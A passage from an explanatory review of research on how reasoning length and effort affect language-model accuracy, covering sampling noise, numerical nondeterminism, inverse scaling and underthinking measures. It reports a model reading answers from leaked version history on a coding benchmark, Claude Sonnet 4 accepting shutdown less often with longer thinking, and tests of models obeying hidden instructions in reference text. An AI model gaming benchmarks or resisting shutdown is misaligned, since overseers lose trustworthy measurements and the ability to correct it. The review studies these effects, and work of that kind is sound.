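A positive flip doesn't necessarily come from better reasoning, either. On 44 programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol's score rose from 61.4 percent at low effort to 77.3 percent at extra high. But the project files included their version history, which could contain the correct fix. The model read the fix on 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and 75 percent at extra high. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, it scored 59.1 percent at both levels.

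The losses are just as easy to misread, because Sun and colleagues ran each Terminal-Bench task only once per effort level. When they examined four runs per task on another programming benchmark, losses occurred at rates comparable to chance. They therefore report the losses as observed reversals and don't claim that more effort made the model worse at those tasks. Any count of flips needs to be compared with the number expected by chance.

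### Correcting for sampling noise

Suppose a model gives answer k to some question with probability p_k at a small budget and q_k at a large one. Run it once at each budget. Both runs give answer k with probability p_k × q_k, so the chance that they disagree is

disagreement between budgets = 1 − Σ p_k q_k,

where Σ means adding up over all the possible answers. By the same reasoning, two runs at the small budget disagree with probability 1 − Σ p_k², and two runs at the large budget with probability 1 − Σ q_k². The average of those is the disagreement within budgets. Subtracting it leaves

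½ Σ p_k² + ½ Σ q_k² − Σ p_k q_k = ½ Σ (p_k − q_k)².

This excess disagreement is zero if the two budgets give the same probabilities. It is 1 if the model always gives one answer at the small budget and always a different one at the large budget. Here are some values for a yes-or-no question:

| Yes/no at small budget | Yes/no at large budget | Disagreement between budgets | Average disagreement within budgets | Excess |
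|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 70/30 | 42% | 42% | 0 points |
| 70/30 | 50/50 | 50% | 46% | 4 points |
| 95/5 | 75/25 | 27.5% | 23.5% | 4 points |
| 90/10 | 10/90 | 82% | 18% | 64 points |

In the top row, the budget has no effect on the chance of a yes, yet a study with one run per budget would find a flip 42 percent of the time. When the chance of a yes falls from 70 to 50 percent between budgets, the flip rate rises only to 50 percent. With two possible answers, the flip rate exceeds the average disagreement between runs at the same budget by the square of the shift in probability. A shift of 20 points therefore adds 4 points of disagreement, and a shift of 10 points adds 1.

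Counting flips is therefore a poor way to detect small shifts. If most questions shift in the same direction, it is better to compare the average rate of yes answers at the two budgets. But shifts in opposite directions cancel in that average. The excess can reveal changes that the average misses because it adds up the squares of the shifts, which are positive in either direction.

Estimating the excess requires at least two runs per question at each budget. For example, a model might answer yes three times and no once at low effort, then yes once and no three times at high effort. At each level, three of the six possible pairs of runs disagree, so the disagreement within budgets is 50 percent. Of the 16 pairs with one run from each level, ten disagree, or 62.5 percent, so the estimated excess is 12.5 points. Putting the observed yes shares of 75 and 25 percent into the formula would give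 25 points, which is too high because shares based on four runs differ partly by chance. An estimate from a single question is still very rough and can even be negative, but it becomes useful when averaged over many questions.

By the same arithmetic, negative flips are weak evidence of harm. If a model is right with probability p at the small budget and q at the large one, a positive flip has probability (1 − p)q and a negative flip has probability p(1 − q). With p = 0.7 and q = 0.8 on every question, 24 percent of answers flip positively and 14 percent flip negatively, even though longer thinking improved the model's chances on every question.

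Stricter tests have the same weakness. Sun and colleagues counted a science question as solved if any of four attempts succeeded, so a question was lost only if Inkling failed all four. But a model that solves a question one time in four at both effort levels still has a 22 percent chance of solving it at least once at the first level and then failing every attempt at the second. Adding budgets makes false alarms more common. If a model gets a question right 95 percent of the time at every budget, there is a 26 percent chance that seven independent runs, one per budget, will show it right at one budget and wrong at a larger one.

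Sun and colleagues advise starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if an outside check finds the answer wrong. On every benchmark, this did at least as well as always using the highest effort. Chance probably explains some of that advantage too, because a second attempt can succeed even at the same effort. Retrying at the same level would show how much.

### How much repeated runs differ

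*EarthRecord* (2026) measured run-to-run noise directly for some of the newest models by giving each one the same 226 questions about changes in satellite images three times. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on some passes and wrong on others for 13 questions, Claude Haiku 5.5 for 83, and GPT-6 Luna for 100. On each of these questions, two of the three possible pairs of passes disagree, so two runs at the same budget would disagree on about 4 percent of all questions for Opus 5.5 and about 29 percent for Luna. A flip rate of 10 percent between two effort levels would be well above noise for Opus 5.5 and well below it for Luna.

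In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran every combination of system and task 30 times, covering 12 models and ten prompting methods on six tasks. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several documents, o4-mini, the better model, beat Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88 percent of paired runs. The researchers also split the variation in the models' scores by source. Differences between whole repeats accounted for 0.6 percent, while 26.7 percent remained unexplained after controlling for the task, the model, the question and how well each model did on each question. Most of that remainder probably comes from the same model scoring differently on the same question in different runs. These differences hardly affect the overall benchmark score because gains on some questions cancel losses on others.

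In a separate test, Potatmitis and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of three models, with ten runs at each setting. Token use rose steadily with effort, but the differences in quality were no larger than run-to-run variation could explain. They conclude that more effort makes answers neither better nor steadier. That conclusion is too broad, because effort clearly matters for some models on some tasks. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 72.3 percent at low effort to 97.3 percent at extra high on the 30 problems of a 2026 maths competition, with ten attempts at each problem.

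Models are somewhat inconsistent even on very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can answer, grouped in families of four close variants. The top five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but the average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and variants. That drop can reflect the changes in wording as well as sampling noise. The test also overstates how inconsistent models are on easy questions in general, because the team kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries.

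### Why temperature zero doesn't remove the noise

Setting the temperature to zero may do little to reduce the variation between repeated runs. Potatmitis and colleagues compared temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7 and found that scores varied about as much at 0 as at 0.7.

Part of the cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI. The next number after 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 gives 0.0043, and adding 1 to that gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. But if 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that also rounds down, so the total is 1.

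A language model does a huge number of such additions, in an order that depends on the hardware and on how the software divides the work. A different order changes the text only when two tokens are nearly tied. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75 to 43.91 percent on one setup, but "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 percent on another, so the two texts diverged at that word.

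Reasoning models are especially sensitive to changes in hardware and batch size because their traces are long. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 setups that differed only in the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size (how many requests are processed together). On the 30 problems of a 2024 maths competition, the accuracy of a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, or almost three problems. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model of similar size, it was 1.71 points. The length of the reasoning model's traces also varied, with a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens on the average problem. With 32-bit numbers, both kinds of variation disappeared on this test. On a set of 500 maths problems, the standard deviation of accuracy was only about one point even in BF16, as would be expected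 if changes between right and wrong answers mostly cancel out.

People who use a hosted model can't choose what else is in their batch. Verma tested the effect of batch size with one fixed prompt to Qwen3-8B. With eight copies of the prompt in the batch, the output differed from token 58 on from what the model gave when the prompt ran alone, but batches of 32 and 128 copies gave the original text. One prompt can't establish how often this happens. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites an analysis in which Thinking Machines Lab names batching as a main reason why hosted models' answers vary. It also cites earlier measurements in which accuracy changed by ten percent or more between repeated runs at temperature zero. Software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of the batch can make outputs identical, but most published experiments did not use it.

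### Flips under a cap the model can't see

This matters for the largest count of flips between budgets, which comes from the hard-cap study by Guedes de Souza and Panisson. They ran each combination of model, question and cap once, for a total of 56,476 runs. Between 3.6 and 25.8 percent of questions were non-monotone, depending on the model and the benchmark. When they excluded runs that hit the cap, the range was about 3 to 19 percent. They conclude that overthinking is a genuine failure of reasoning in these cases.

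The design can't support the conclusion that extra thinking misleads the model. The paper prints its prompts in full, and they don't mention the cap, so a greedy run that finishes under one cap should produce the same thinking and answer under a larger one.

The study lists 1,193 cases in which a model was right at a lower cap and wrong at a higher one, having finished its answer both times:

| Model | Hosting services used | Grade-school maths | Competition maths | Graduate science |
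|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 3 | 550 | 88 | 74 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 | 65 | 9 | 4 |
| Llama 70B | 1 | 159 | 93 | 45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1 | 46 | 52 | 8 |

These 550 cases are probably pairs of runs, though the paper's caption describes them as separate questions. The maths set has 1,319 questions, so 550 separate questions would be 42 percent of the set, far more than the paper's non-monotone rate for that model.

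If longer thinking did not cause these flips, the most likely explanation is differences in how the services ran the models. Llama 8B, which had the most flips, ran on three services, which may use different chips and software. Using several services can't explain all the flips, because Llama 70B ran on only one and still had 297 cases, but rounding and batching can create noise within a single service too. The program that read the answers may also have added some flips. It would give identical texts the same score, but when two texts differed, a harmless change in layout could have made it pick out the wrong number or letter.

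Two other findings that the paper takes as signs of overthinking could equally be noise. Most drops occurred at caps of 1,024 or more, but that is also where most pairs of finished runs are. Between 86 and 94 percent of the non-monotone questions were non-monotone for only one of the four models, as expected if near-ties between tokens fall in different places in different models. Running every question twice at the same cap would have settled whether these findings are noise. If finished answers flip as often between two runs at 4,096 tokens as between 1,024 and 4,096, the cap has no effect on them.

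The study does show that a token cap can change which model looks best. On grade-school maths, Llama 70B led at 256 tokens with 62 percent, and gpt-oss-20b led at 4,096 with 95 percent. This is useful to anyone who has to run a model under a tight limit, although much of the change comes from which models finish within the cap.

Zhou and colleagues avoid the hidden-cap problem because they used budget forcing to shorten and lengthen the traces themselves. But their flip counts are inconsistent with their reported accuracy. For one model on 60 competition problems, they count 43 positive and 61 negative flips between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The model should therefore have ended with 18 fewer correct answers, a fall of 30 percentage points, yet they report that accuracy rose from 53.8 to 54.9 percent over the same range. Their definitions are useful, but it would be unwise to rely on their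 claim that negative flips begin to outnumber positive ones at about 7,000 tokens.

### Tasks on which longer thinking does worse

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) provide much better evidence that longer thinking can do harm in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, because they varied the length of thinking on purpose. In their controlled setting, they prompted Claude and the open models with a token budget and a phrase ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink", and ran OpenAI's models at low, medium or high effort. They ran each condition three times. The models thought longer when asked to, though not in proportion.

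In their natural setting, the prompt did not mention a budget. The team sampled five answers to each question and compared the shortest with the longest. This holds the question fixed, but the team did not assign the lengths, so a run may be long because it had already gone wrong. Where the two settings give different results, the controlled one is better evidence of what extra thinking does.

| Task | Asked to think longer | Runs that happened to be longer |
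|---|---|---|
| Counting two objects, with irrelevant number puzzles | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90%; o3 was stable | Opus 4 fell by a similar amount; DeepSeek-R1 fell from 70% to 30% with five puzzles |
| Counting two objects, with irrelevant Python code | Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to about 80%; o3 improved; DeepSeek-R1 stayed level | Opus 4 fell by less; DeepSeek-R1 stayed level |
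| Predicting students' grades, with no examples | Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini got worse; other models varied | Mostly level or noisy |
| Logic-grid puzzles | Mixed; Opus 4 rose, fell and recovered | Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 all got worse |

The counting questions are very easy. The model has to say how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, but the prompt also includes some irrelevant probabilities or a few lines of code. With little or no thinking, Opus 4 nearly always answered two. In longer traces, models focused on the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, then returned to the details and answered incorrectly.

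Sampling noise can't explain this drop in accuracy. A model that is right almost every time at the small budget gives almost no conflicting answers within that budget, and it has hardly any wrong answers to turn into positive flips. When its accuracy falls to 85 percent at the large budget, nearly all of the drop has to be negative flips caused by the change of condition. It is less certain that longer thinking caused them, because the conditions also differed in wording. Telling a model to "ultrathink" about two pieces of fruit might lead it to treat the question as a trick.

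Familiar wording also misled models. Gema and colleagues wrote questions that resemble well-known puzzles but have trivial answers. In one, they gave the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models often began solving the familiar puzzle instead. In the controlled setting, adding irrelevant sentences helped, most of all for o3, presumably because they made the puzzle harder to recognize.

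In the grades task, a model had to predict a student's grade from facts such as study hours, sleep and stress. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the true grade. Without thinking, Opus 4 relied mostly on study hours. As the thinking budget grew, its predictions followed sleep and stress more closely and became less accurate. Including eight or sixteen worked examples in the prompt largely prevented this by giving the model something to check the facts against.

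Gema and colleagues acknowledge that they built or picked these tasks to find failures. Accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks held up with longer thinking. Their results show that extra thinking can turn right answers into wrong ones, but not how often this happens on ordinary questions.

### Stated willingness to be shut down

The same study tested 15 sets of safety questions, which call for a choice or preference instead of a fact. One set, Survival Instinct, is about how models feel about being switched off. In a typical question, the developers have built a better assistant and plan to unplug the current one, and the model must answer whether it is okay with that. As Claude Sonnet 4 thought longer, the share of its answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60 to 47 percent. The share rose slightly for o3, from 72 to 76 percent, and stayed at 71 to 72 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

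With thinking turned off, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any sense of self-preservation. With a thinking budget of 16,384 tokens, it often wrote that it was reluctant to lose the chance to talk and help, while questioning whether that reluctance was real or simulated. Gema and colleagues suggest that longer thinking may bring out preferences that don't show in short answers. It is equally plausible that a model asked to examine its feelings at length writes what people usually write when they do that, and the answers alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

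Sonnet 4's result is also the most striking of many. Gema and colleagues chose this question set because its trends were clear, and results on most of the other safety sets were flat or noisy across all models. With so many combinations of model and question set, a few would show a trend by chance. The 13-point drop is worth taking seriously, but only as a finding about one model and one set of questions.

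The average also doesn't show what happened on individual questions. Sonnet 4 might have become 13 points less likely to accept shutdown on every question, a slight change in a model whose answers already varied between runs. The excess disagreement between budgets would then be under 2 points, and most of the flips would be noise. Alternatively, the model might have changed its mind completely on 13 percent of the questions and not at all on the rest, which would make the excess 13 points. Three runs per budget were enough to begin telling these cases apart, but the published figures give only the average.

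*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on 18 two-option dilemmas, 40 times each at five effort levels. On any single dilemma, the model made nearly the same choice every time. These choices cancelled out across dilemmas, so on average it chose each option about half the time and misleadingly appeared indifferent. Raising the effort did not make the choices less consistent, but this is weak evidence about the effect of thinking, because the model produced no reasoning at the lower levels and reasoned on only about a fifth of prompts at the highest.

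### Evidence from 2026

Later studies, most of which used new tasks, confirm that irrelevant material is a common trigger. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) set no thinking budget and sorted five answers per question by length. Longer answers were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on two others when the prompt had no distracting text. Once misleading passages were added, longer answers were less accurate for every model on every benchmark. The passages also made answers longer in general, so the trend may partly reflect runs that were long because the model had already been misled.

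*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested the effect of thinking directly by turning it on and off. It hid stray instructions inside reference text and measured whether models ignored them. Thinking made Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters worse at ignoring the instructions, though it helped some larger models. The harm may shrink as models improve, but the larger models also had a different internal design, so size may not be the reason.

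Models were also worse at recognizing questions with no determinate answer when they reasoned first. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) assigned five lengths of reasoning and tested whether models recognized that a question could not be settled. They did so 77.1 percent of the time when answering directly and 62.1 percent with the longest reasoning. On control questions that did have an answer, accuracy stayed near 82 percent at every length. Whether the models reasoned at all mattered more than how long they reasoned. More than two thirds of the fall came between answering directly and the shortest reasoning, and longer reasoning lowered the rate by only another 4.4 points.

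Extra effort often makes no clear difference. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested whether models can follow what people in a story know and believe. More effort did not significantly change accuracy on its two simpler benchmarks, and the paper reports that long thinking hurt performance only on more complex questions.

In the most recent comparison, one current model scored higher with more effort and another scored lower. *CaveBench* (2026) asked models to work out physical mechanisms from images, using the same 200 questions at low and high effort. OpenAI's Sol rose from 59.5 to 74 percent, while Google's Gemini fell from 15.5 to 8 percent, or from 31 correct answers to 16. A fall that size would be unusual if effort made no difference. Sol also fell from 70 to 50 percent on one mechanism, which involves light passing through stressed material. Each mechanism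 had only ten questions, so this is a net loss of two answers, and repeated runs at one setting could easily differ by as much.

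## Underthinking and how it is measured

A long reasoning trace isn't necessarily thorough. A model can use thousands of tokens starting one approach after another without finishing any, and may abandon one that would have led to the correct answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) named this underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. Measuring it requires judging whether an abandoned approach would have succeeded, and the published measures differ mainly in how they do this.

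A model can switch thoughts without changing its answer. In the train problem, it might work out that the train gets in at 1:15 and then write "Alternatively, work backwards from the meeting." It then finds that the traveller has to be at the station by 1:10, before the train arrives, so the answer is no either way. The switch counts as underthinking because adding twenty minutes to 1:15 would have settled the question, but it made the response only a sentence or two longer. Wang and colleagues therefore concentrate on wrong answers, where a dropped approach might have led to the right one.

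### Splitting a trace into thoughts

The study covered two open reasoning models that were current in early 2025, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, along with a preview version of R1. The questions came from the hardest level of MATH-500 (a set of school competition problems), from GPQA Diamond, and from AIME, an American maths competition with 30 problems a year.

To divide the traces into thoughts, the team read some of QwQ's traces and collected expressions that tend to introduce a new approach, such as "alternatively". Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary language model, then searched every trace for such expressions and judged whether each one marked a real change of approach. A new thought began only at a real change, and by this method one of QwQ's traces contained 25 thoughts.

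Wrong answers used 225 percent more tokens than right ones and contained 418 percent more thought switches. In two ordinary models, right and wrong answers did not differ significantly in length. If both averages describe the same runs, the typical thought in a wrong answer was roughly 60 percent as long as one in a right answer. These figures are still the standard description of the problem, for example in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), although the models behind them are about two years old.

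Searching for marker phrases misses switches that the model makes without using one. In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a model that got stuck on the angles of a regular polygon and moved to coordinates with the words "Let me think about the coordinates...", which contain none of their listed markers. To catch such cases, they also count a switch when the model is highly uncertain about its next token both at the end of one paragraph and at the start of the next. They set the uncertainty threshold so that at least 80 percent of the boundaries it found were real changes of direction.

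### The underthinking score

Wang and colleagues also wanted a single number for how much of a failed run came after a good idea. For each wrong answer, they find the first thought that could have led to the correct answer and count the tokens up to the end of it. The score is

underthinking score = mean over wrong answers of (1 − tokens up to the end of the first correct thought / all tokens).

A wrong answer with no correct thought in it contributes zero, on the grounds that the model didn't understand the problem and had nothing worth pursuing.

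Their main example is the trace with 25 thoughts. The problem gives two equations, and in its first thought QwQ recognized that they resemble the equations of two ellipses, which is a workable start. That thought ended after 411 tokens. The model then spent about 7,270 more tokens on other approaches and finished with a guess, which was wrong. With 7,681 tokens in total, the score for this answer is

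1 − 411/7,681 = 0.946.

The averages for the two main models, multiplied by 100, were as follows:

| Test | QwQ accuracy | QwQ score | DeepSeek-R1 accuracy | DeepSeek-R1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, hardest level | 84.3% | 58.2 | 92.5% | 65.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.6% | 48.3 | 73.2% | 58.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 46.7% | 65.0 | 73.3% | 37.0 |

These scores are easy to overinterpret. An average of 58 could mean that every wrong answer contained a good idea about two fifths of the way through, or that 60 percent of wrong answers had one right at the start and the rest had none. The score also depends on length, so a model that writes longer traces when it fails will tend to look worse. If QwQ had given up on the ellipse problem after 2,000 tokens, dropping the same idea at the same place would have given a score of 0.79 instead of 0.946.

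On AIME, DeepSeek-R1 is more accurate than QwQ and has a much lower underthinking score, and Wang and colleagues suggest that its reasoning stays focused there even when it fails. But its score of 37 is based on only eight wrong answers, because it solved 22 of the 30 problems (73.3 percent). Elsewhere in the paper, they sampled 32 answers to each problem and averaged the score over all of them, counting right answers as zero. DeepSeek-R1 scored 14.6 with 26.2 percent of its answers wrong, or about 56 per wrong answer. The same calculation gives about 66 for QwQ, so most of the difference between the two models disappears with more data.

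### Did the dropped thoughts lead anywhere?

A more basic difficulty is deciding which thoughts were correct. Wang and colleagues used two language models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which means they were trained on R1's output. Each model received the problem, one thought, and the correct answer, and had to judge whether the thought could lead to that answer and rate its confidence from 0 to 2. A thought counted as correct if either model gave a 2.

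By this test, more than 70 percent of wrong answers contained at least one correct thought. If that is right, most failures on these problems came from not following through on a usable idea.

The problem is that the judges knew the answer, so they could easily imagine a route to it from almost any sensible beginning. Even a thought that only restates the equations could pass, since every successful solution starts that way.

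Wang and colleagues checked their judges on the final thought of 90 QwQ answers. The judges recognized 82.9 percent of the 35 correct thoughts and rejected 81.8 percent of the 55 incorrect ones, wrongly accepting ten. They take this as a sign that the method works, and the result is decent for a single thought. But a wrong answer contains many thoughts, and wrongly accepting any one of them can make the answer appear to contain a correct thought.

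Suppose a trace contains ten thoughts, all of them hopeless, and the judges' mistakes are independent of one another. The chance that at least one thought passes is

1 − 0.818^10 = 0.87.

So 87 percent of such traces would seem to contain a correct thought. The figure is 70 percent for traces with six incorrect thoughts and 99 percent for traces with 25, as in the ellipse example. The paper also reports that in more than half of these answers, over a tenth of the thoughts were correct. Judges that mark 18 percent of incorrect thoughts as correct would produce that result too.

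Wang and colleagues don't make this calculation, and there are reasons not to rely on it too heavily. It assumes the judges' mistakes are independent, which they surely aren't. A judge may accept every thought about a problem it can solve by itself and none about a problem it can't. In the extreme case, where the judges are wrong about every thought on 18.2 percent of problems and never wrong elsewhere, only 18.2 percent of hopeless traces would seem to contain a correct thought, however many thoughts they had. The error rate is also uncertain, because it comes from ten errors in 55 examples. That is compatible with a true rate from about 10 to 30 percent, which would put the result for ten independent thoughts between about 65 and 97 percent.

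The check also used final thoughts, which usually state an answer. A judge can reject a wrong final thought by comparing its answer with the correct one, but an unfinished early thought has no answer to compare. The error rate could therefore be higher than 18 percent on early thoughts, which raise the underthinking score the most.

The 70 percent figure isn't good evidence for how common underthinking is, because the judges could have produced a figure of that size even if few of those traces contained a good idea. Some surely did, and the figure could still be right.

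Peng and colleagues test whether a thought is promising without revealing the answer. They give the model the question and one thought from its own trace, and make it almost impossible for the model to write words such as "wait", "but" and "however", so that it has to continue that line of reasoning. A thought counts as promising if the model then reaches the correct answer. They report that Qwen3-8B and a small model distilled from R1 often had a promising thought early but kept switching to other thoughts.

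This is a better test because the small model finishes the thought, but it has the same weakness as Wang and Zhu's free continuations. The small model solves 82 percent of MATH-500 on its own, so it may succeed by ignoring a useless thought. To find out whether a thought helps, one would have to compare the model's success rate when it continues from that thought with its success rate when it starts from the question alone.

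### Hard questions produce both switches and errors

These objections don't affect the 418 percent figure, because the comparison between right and wrong answers doesn't depend on the judges. But Wang and colleagues also found that every model they tested switched more often as the MATH-500 problems got harder. As with trace length, difficulty alone could explain why switching is more common in wrong answers, even if switching never does any harm.

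Differences in problem difficulty alone can make wrong answers contain more switches than right ones. In a hypothetical test with 100 easy and 100 hard problems, a model always switches twice on the easy ones and gets 95 right. On the hard ones, it always switches twelve times and gets 30 right. Among problems of the same difficulty, right and wrong answers contain the same number of switches. But 70 of the 75 wrong answers come from hard problems, so wrong answers average 11.3 switches, while the 125 right answers average 4.4. Wrong answers therefore contain almost 160 percent more switches on average.

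In their published abstract, Wang and colleagues claim only that frequent switching "correlates with incorrect responses". They looked only at the hardest level of MATH-500, which partly controls for difficulty, but problems within that level still differ a lot.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SmartSwitch*, use a cruder measure, which difficulty affects in the same way. They count every thought shorter than a chosen number of tokens as a case of underthinking. With a limit of 100 tokens, the count rose steadily with the difficulty of the problem and was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. They conclude that harder problems make underthinking worse. But a thought can be short because the model quickly noticed that the idea was bad, which is desirable on a hard problem. The measure also isn't adjusted for the total number of thoughts, so longer traces can have higher counts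 just because they contain more thoughts. The count also depends on the limit chosen. Their example from DeepSeek-R1 has 74 thoughts of around 150 tokens each, most of which would count as underthinking with a limit of 200 tokens but presumably not with a limit of 100.

One remedy is to compare several runs of the same question. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* for ten reasoning models on 300 maths problems and GPQA Diamond, with 16 runs per question. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet draw each trace as a graph and mark the steps that belonged to abandoned attempts, without telling it the correct answer. They then calculated the share of steps marked this way in each run and subtracted the average for that question's 16 runs, which left only the differences between runs of the same question.

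The correlation still held in all ten models and on both sets of questions. Runs with a larger share of abandoned steps were less likely to be right, and this share predicted errors more consistently than trace length did. So difficulty can't fully explain the link between abandoned attempts and wrong answers.

An early mistake could still cause both the abandoned attempts and the wrong answer, so Feng and colleagues edited the traces. They took 240 wrong runs from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, cut each off after a failed attempt, and had the model continue from that point eight times. They repeated this with the failed attempt deleted, and again with a short summary in its place.

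| Model and attempt | Right with attempt kept | Right with attempt deleted | Right with summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed attempt | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed attempt | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first failed attempt | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last failed attempt | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting a failed attempt raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that dead ends continue to influence the model after it has backed out of them. That is plausible, and the results with summaries support it, because in three of the four rows most of the gain remains even though the model still reads that the attempt failed. But all of these runs had ended wrong, and deleting any stretch of a wrong run takes the model back towards a fresh start, which would often go better. Deleting a stretch of the same length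 that wasn't a failed attempt would have been a useful comparison.

More importantly, the measure doesn't distinguish good reasons for abandoning an attempt from bad ones. If an attempt was hopeless, the model was right to abandon it, and its mistake was pursuing it in the first place. A model with many such attempts doesn't need more persistence. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing whether the attempt could still have succeeded when the model abandoned it.

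### Checking whether a branch could still succeed

*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used three tasks for which a computer can work that out exactly. ZebraLogic consists of logic-grid puzzles, with clues that determine who lives in which house and what they drink. In the 24 Game, the player must combine four numbers to make 24, using each number once. PlanBench problems require a legal sequence of actions, such as moving blocks one at a time into a given order. The main results come from 11,718 runs of Qwen3-8B, three for each question.

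Their system, ARBOR, first uses a language model to label each step in the trace as one of seven operations, including deriving a result, assuming a hypothesis, checking something, rejecting a branch and committing to an answer. The model also translates each step into a fixed notation, so that differently worded statements of the same fact look alike. An ordinary program then replays the steps and builds a tree. Each node records the state of the solution at that point, such as the houses filled in so far or the numbers still unused.

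Finally, the program checks whether a correct solution is still reachable from each node. For a logic grid, it compares the state with the puzzle's only solution. In the 24 Game, it tries the arithmetic on the remaining numbers, and on PlanBench, it runs a planning program from the current state. A switch is premature if the model leaves a branch that could still succeed, and justified if the branch no longer could.

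In one of their 24 Game traces, the model had to make 24 from 1, 7, 8 and 12. It started from 12 × 2 and looked for a way to make 2 from the other numbers. It tried 7 − 1 and dividing 7 by something, then wrote that it might use 8 and 12 together instead. This switch was premature, because the first approach leads to a solution, 12 × (8 − 7 + 1) = 24. If the model had begun by adding 12 and 8, switching would have been justified, because 20, 7 and 1 can't make 24.

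Leaving a branch counts as justified if the branch could not succeed, even if the model did not know that. In more than 80 percent of the cases where Qwen3-8B left a branch that could still succeed on ZebraLogic and the 24 Game, it started writing about something else without declaring the branch closed. Li and colleagues found that in the 24 Game, these abandoned branches were typically new ideas that the model had neither tried nor judged.

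The tree can be used to test the switch words that earlier work relied on. Half of the steps containing such a word left a branch that could no longer lead to a solution (58 percent on ZebraLogic, 47 percent on the 24 Game and 51 percent on PlanBench). A method that discourages these words, such as the penalty Wang and colleagues propose, would therefore discourage many justified switches.

Li and colleagues say it would suppress justified switches as often as underthinking. Their own figures suggest a worse ratio. Switch words such as "alternatively" are close to useless for detecting underthinking on these tasks, because only 3.3 percent of the steps containing one were abandonments by ARBOR's definition, and the words missed three quarters of all abandonments. That definition requires the model to give up a whole hypothesis or subgoal, not just move to another spot in the tree.

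### How far to trust the labels

ARBOR's measure of underthinking also produces many false positives. Four language-technology researchers read a sample of flagged steps in context and judged whether the model had abandoned an attempt that was still workable. Of the ARBOR-flagged steps they could decide on, they confirmed 14 of 44, or 32 percent. For steps flagged by switch words, they confirmed 12 of 44, or 27 percent. This two-step difference is too small to show that ARBOR's tree does better. ARBOR found 71 percent of the confirmed cases, compared with 62 percent for switch words, but there were only 21 confirmed cases.

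The reviewers agreed with the program far more often about other failures than about abandonment. They confirmed 79 percent of the steps it flagged for deriving something the facts did not allow. Abandonment is harder to judge because a reader has to see that the model dropped an attempt and that the attempt would have worked. The reviewers couldn't decide 11 of the abandonment cases from the text. When Li and colleagues showed them the program's viability check, they decided nine and agreed with the check on seven of them, but the overall precision did not change.

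It isn't clear whether the program or the volunteers are right about the rest. The program calculates whether 24 can be made, which is more reliable than a volunteer's impression. But its labels also depend on whether the language model read each step correctly, and on a rule for deciding when a model has left a branch for good. If Qwen3-8B writes two sentences about something else and comes back, the program records an abandonment, while a reader may not. About two thirds of what ARBOR counts as underthinking doesn't look like underthinking to a person, which makes the estimates of the harm it does less certain.

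Li and colleagues tuned the method to Qwen3 and say that another family of models would need fresh tuning and checking. They compared three sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and the rate of abandonment did not fall with size, so on this evidence it isn't just a weakness of very small models. Nobody has run the same test on the strongest current models. The method also needs questions with a checkable answer and a finite set of moves, and no program can determine whether a model weighing a moral dilemma dropped a consideration too soon.

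### What abandoning a branch costs

Li and colleagues measure the harm from each kind of failure with an odds ratio. The odds of a wrong ending are the number of wrong endings divided by the number of right ones. The ratio divides the odds for runs with the failure by the odds for runs without it, for the same task and trace length, excluding runs that hit the token limit. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The last column below converts each ratio into the percentage of runs with the failure that would end wrong if 20 percent of comparable runs without it did.

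| What the model does | Median share of the run's tokens that follow from it | Odds ratio for a wrong ending | Wrong endings, if 20% without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a hypothesis that could succeed | 20.8% | 1.07 | 21% |
| Drops a subgoal that it could achieve | 46.7% | 1.24 | 24% |
| Rejects a good branch for a false reason | 37.5% | 0.87 | 18% |
| Derives something its results don't allow | 2.6% | 2.90 | 42% |
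| Commits to an answer its results or the task contradict | 4.9% | 10.12 | 72% |
| Searches on after finding a correct solution | 0.7% | 0.08 | 2% |

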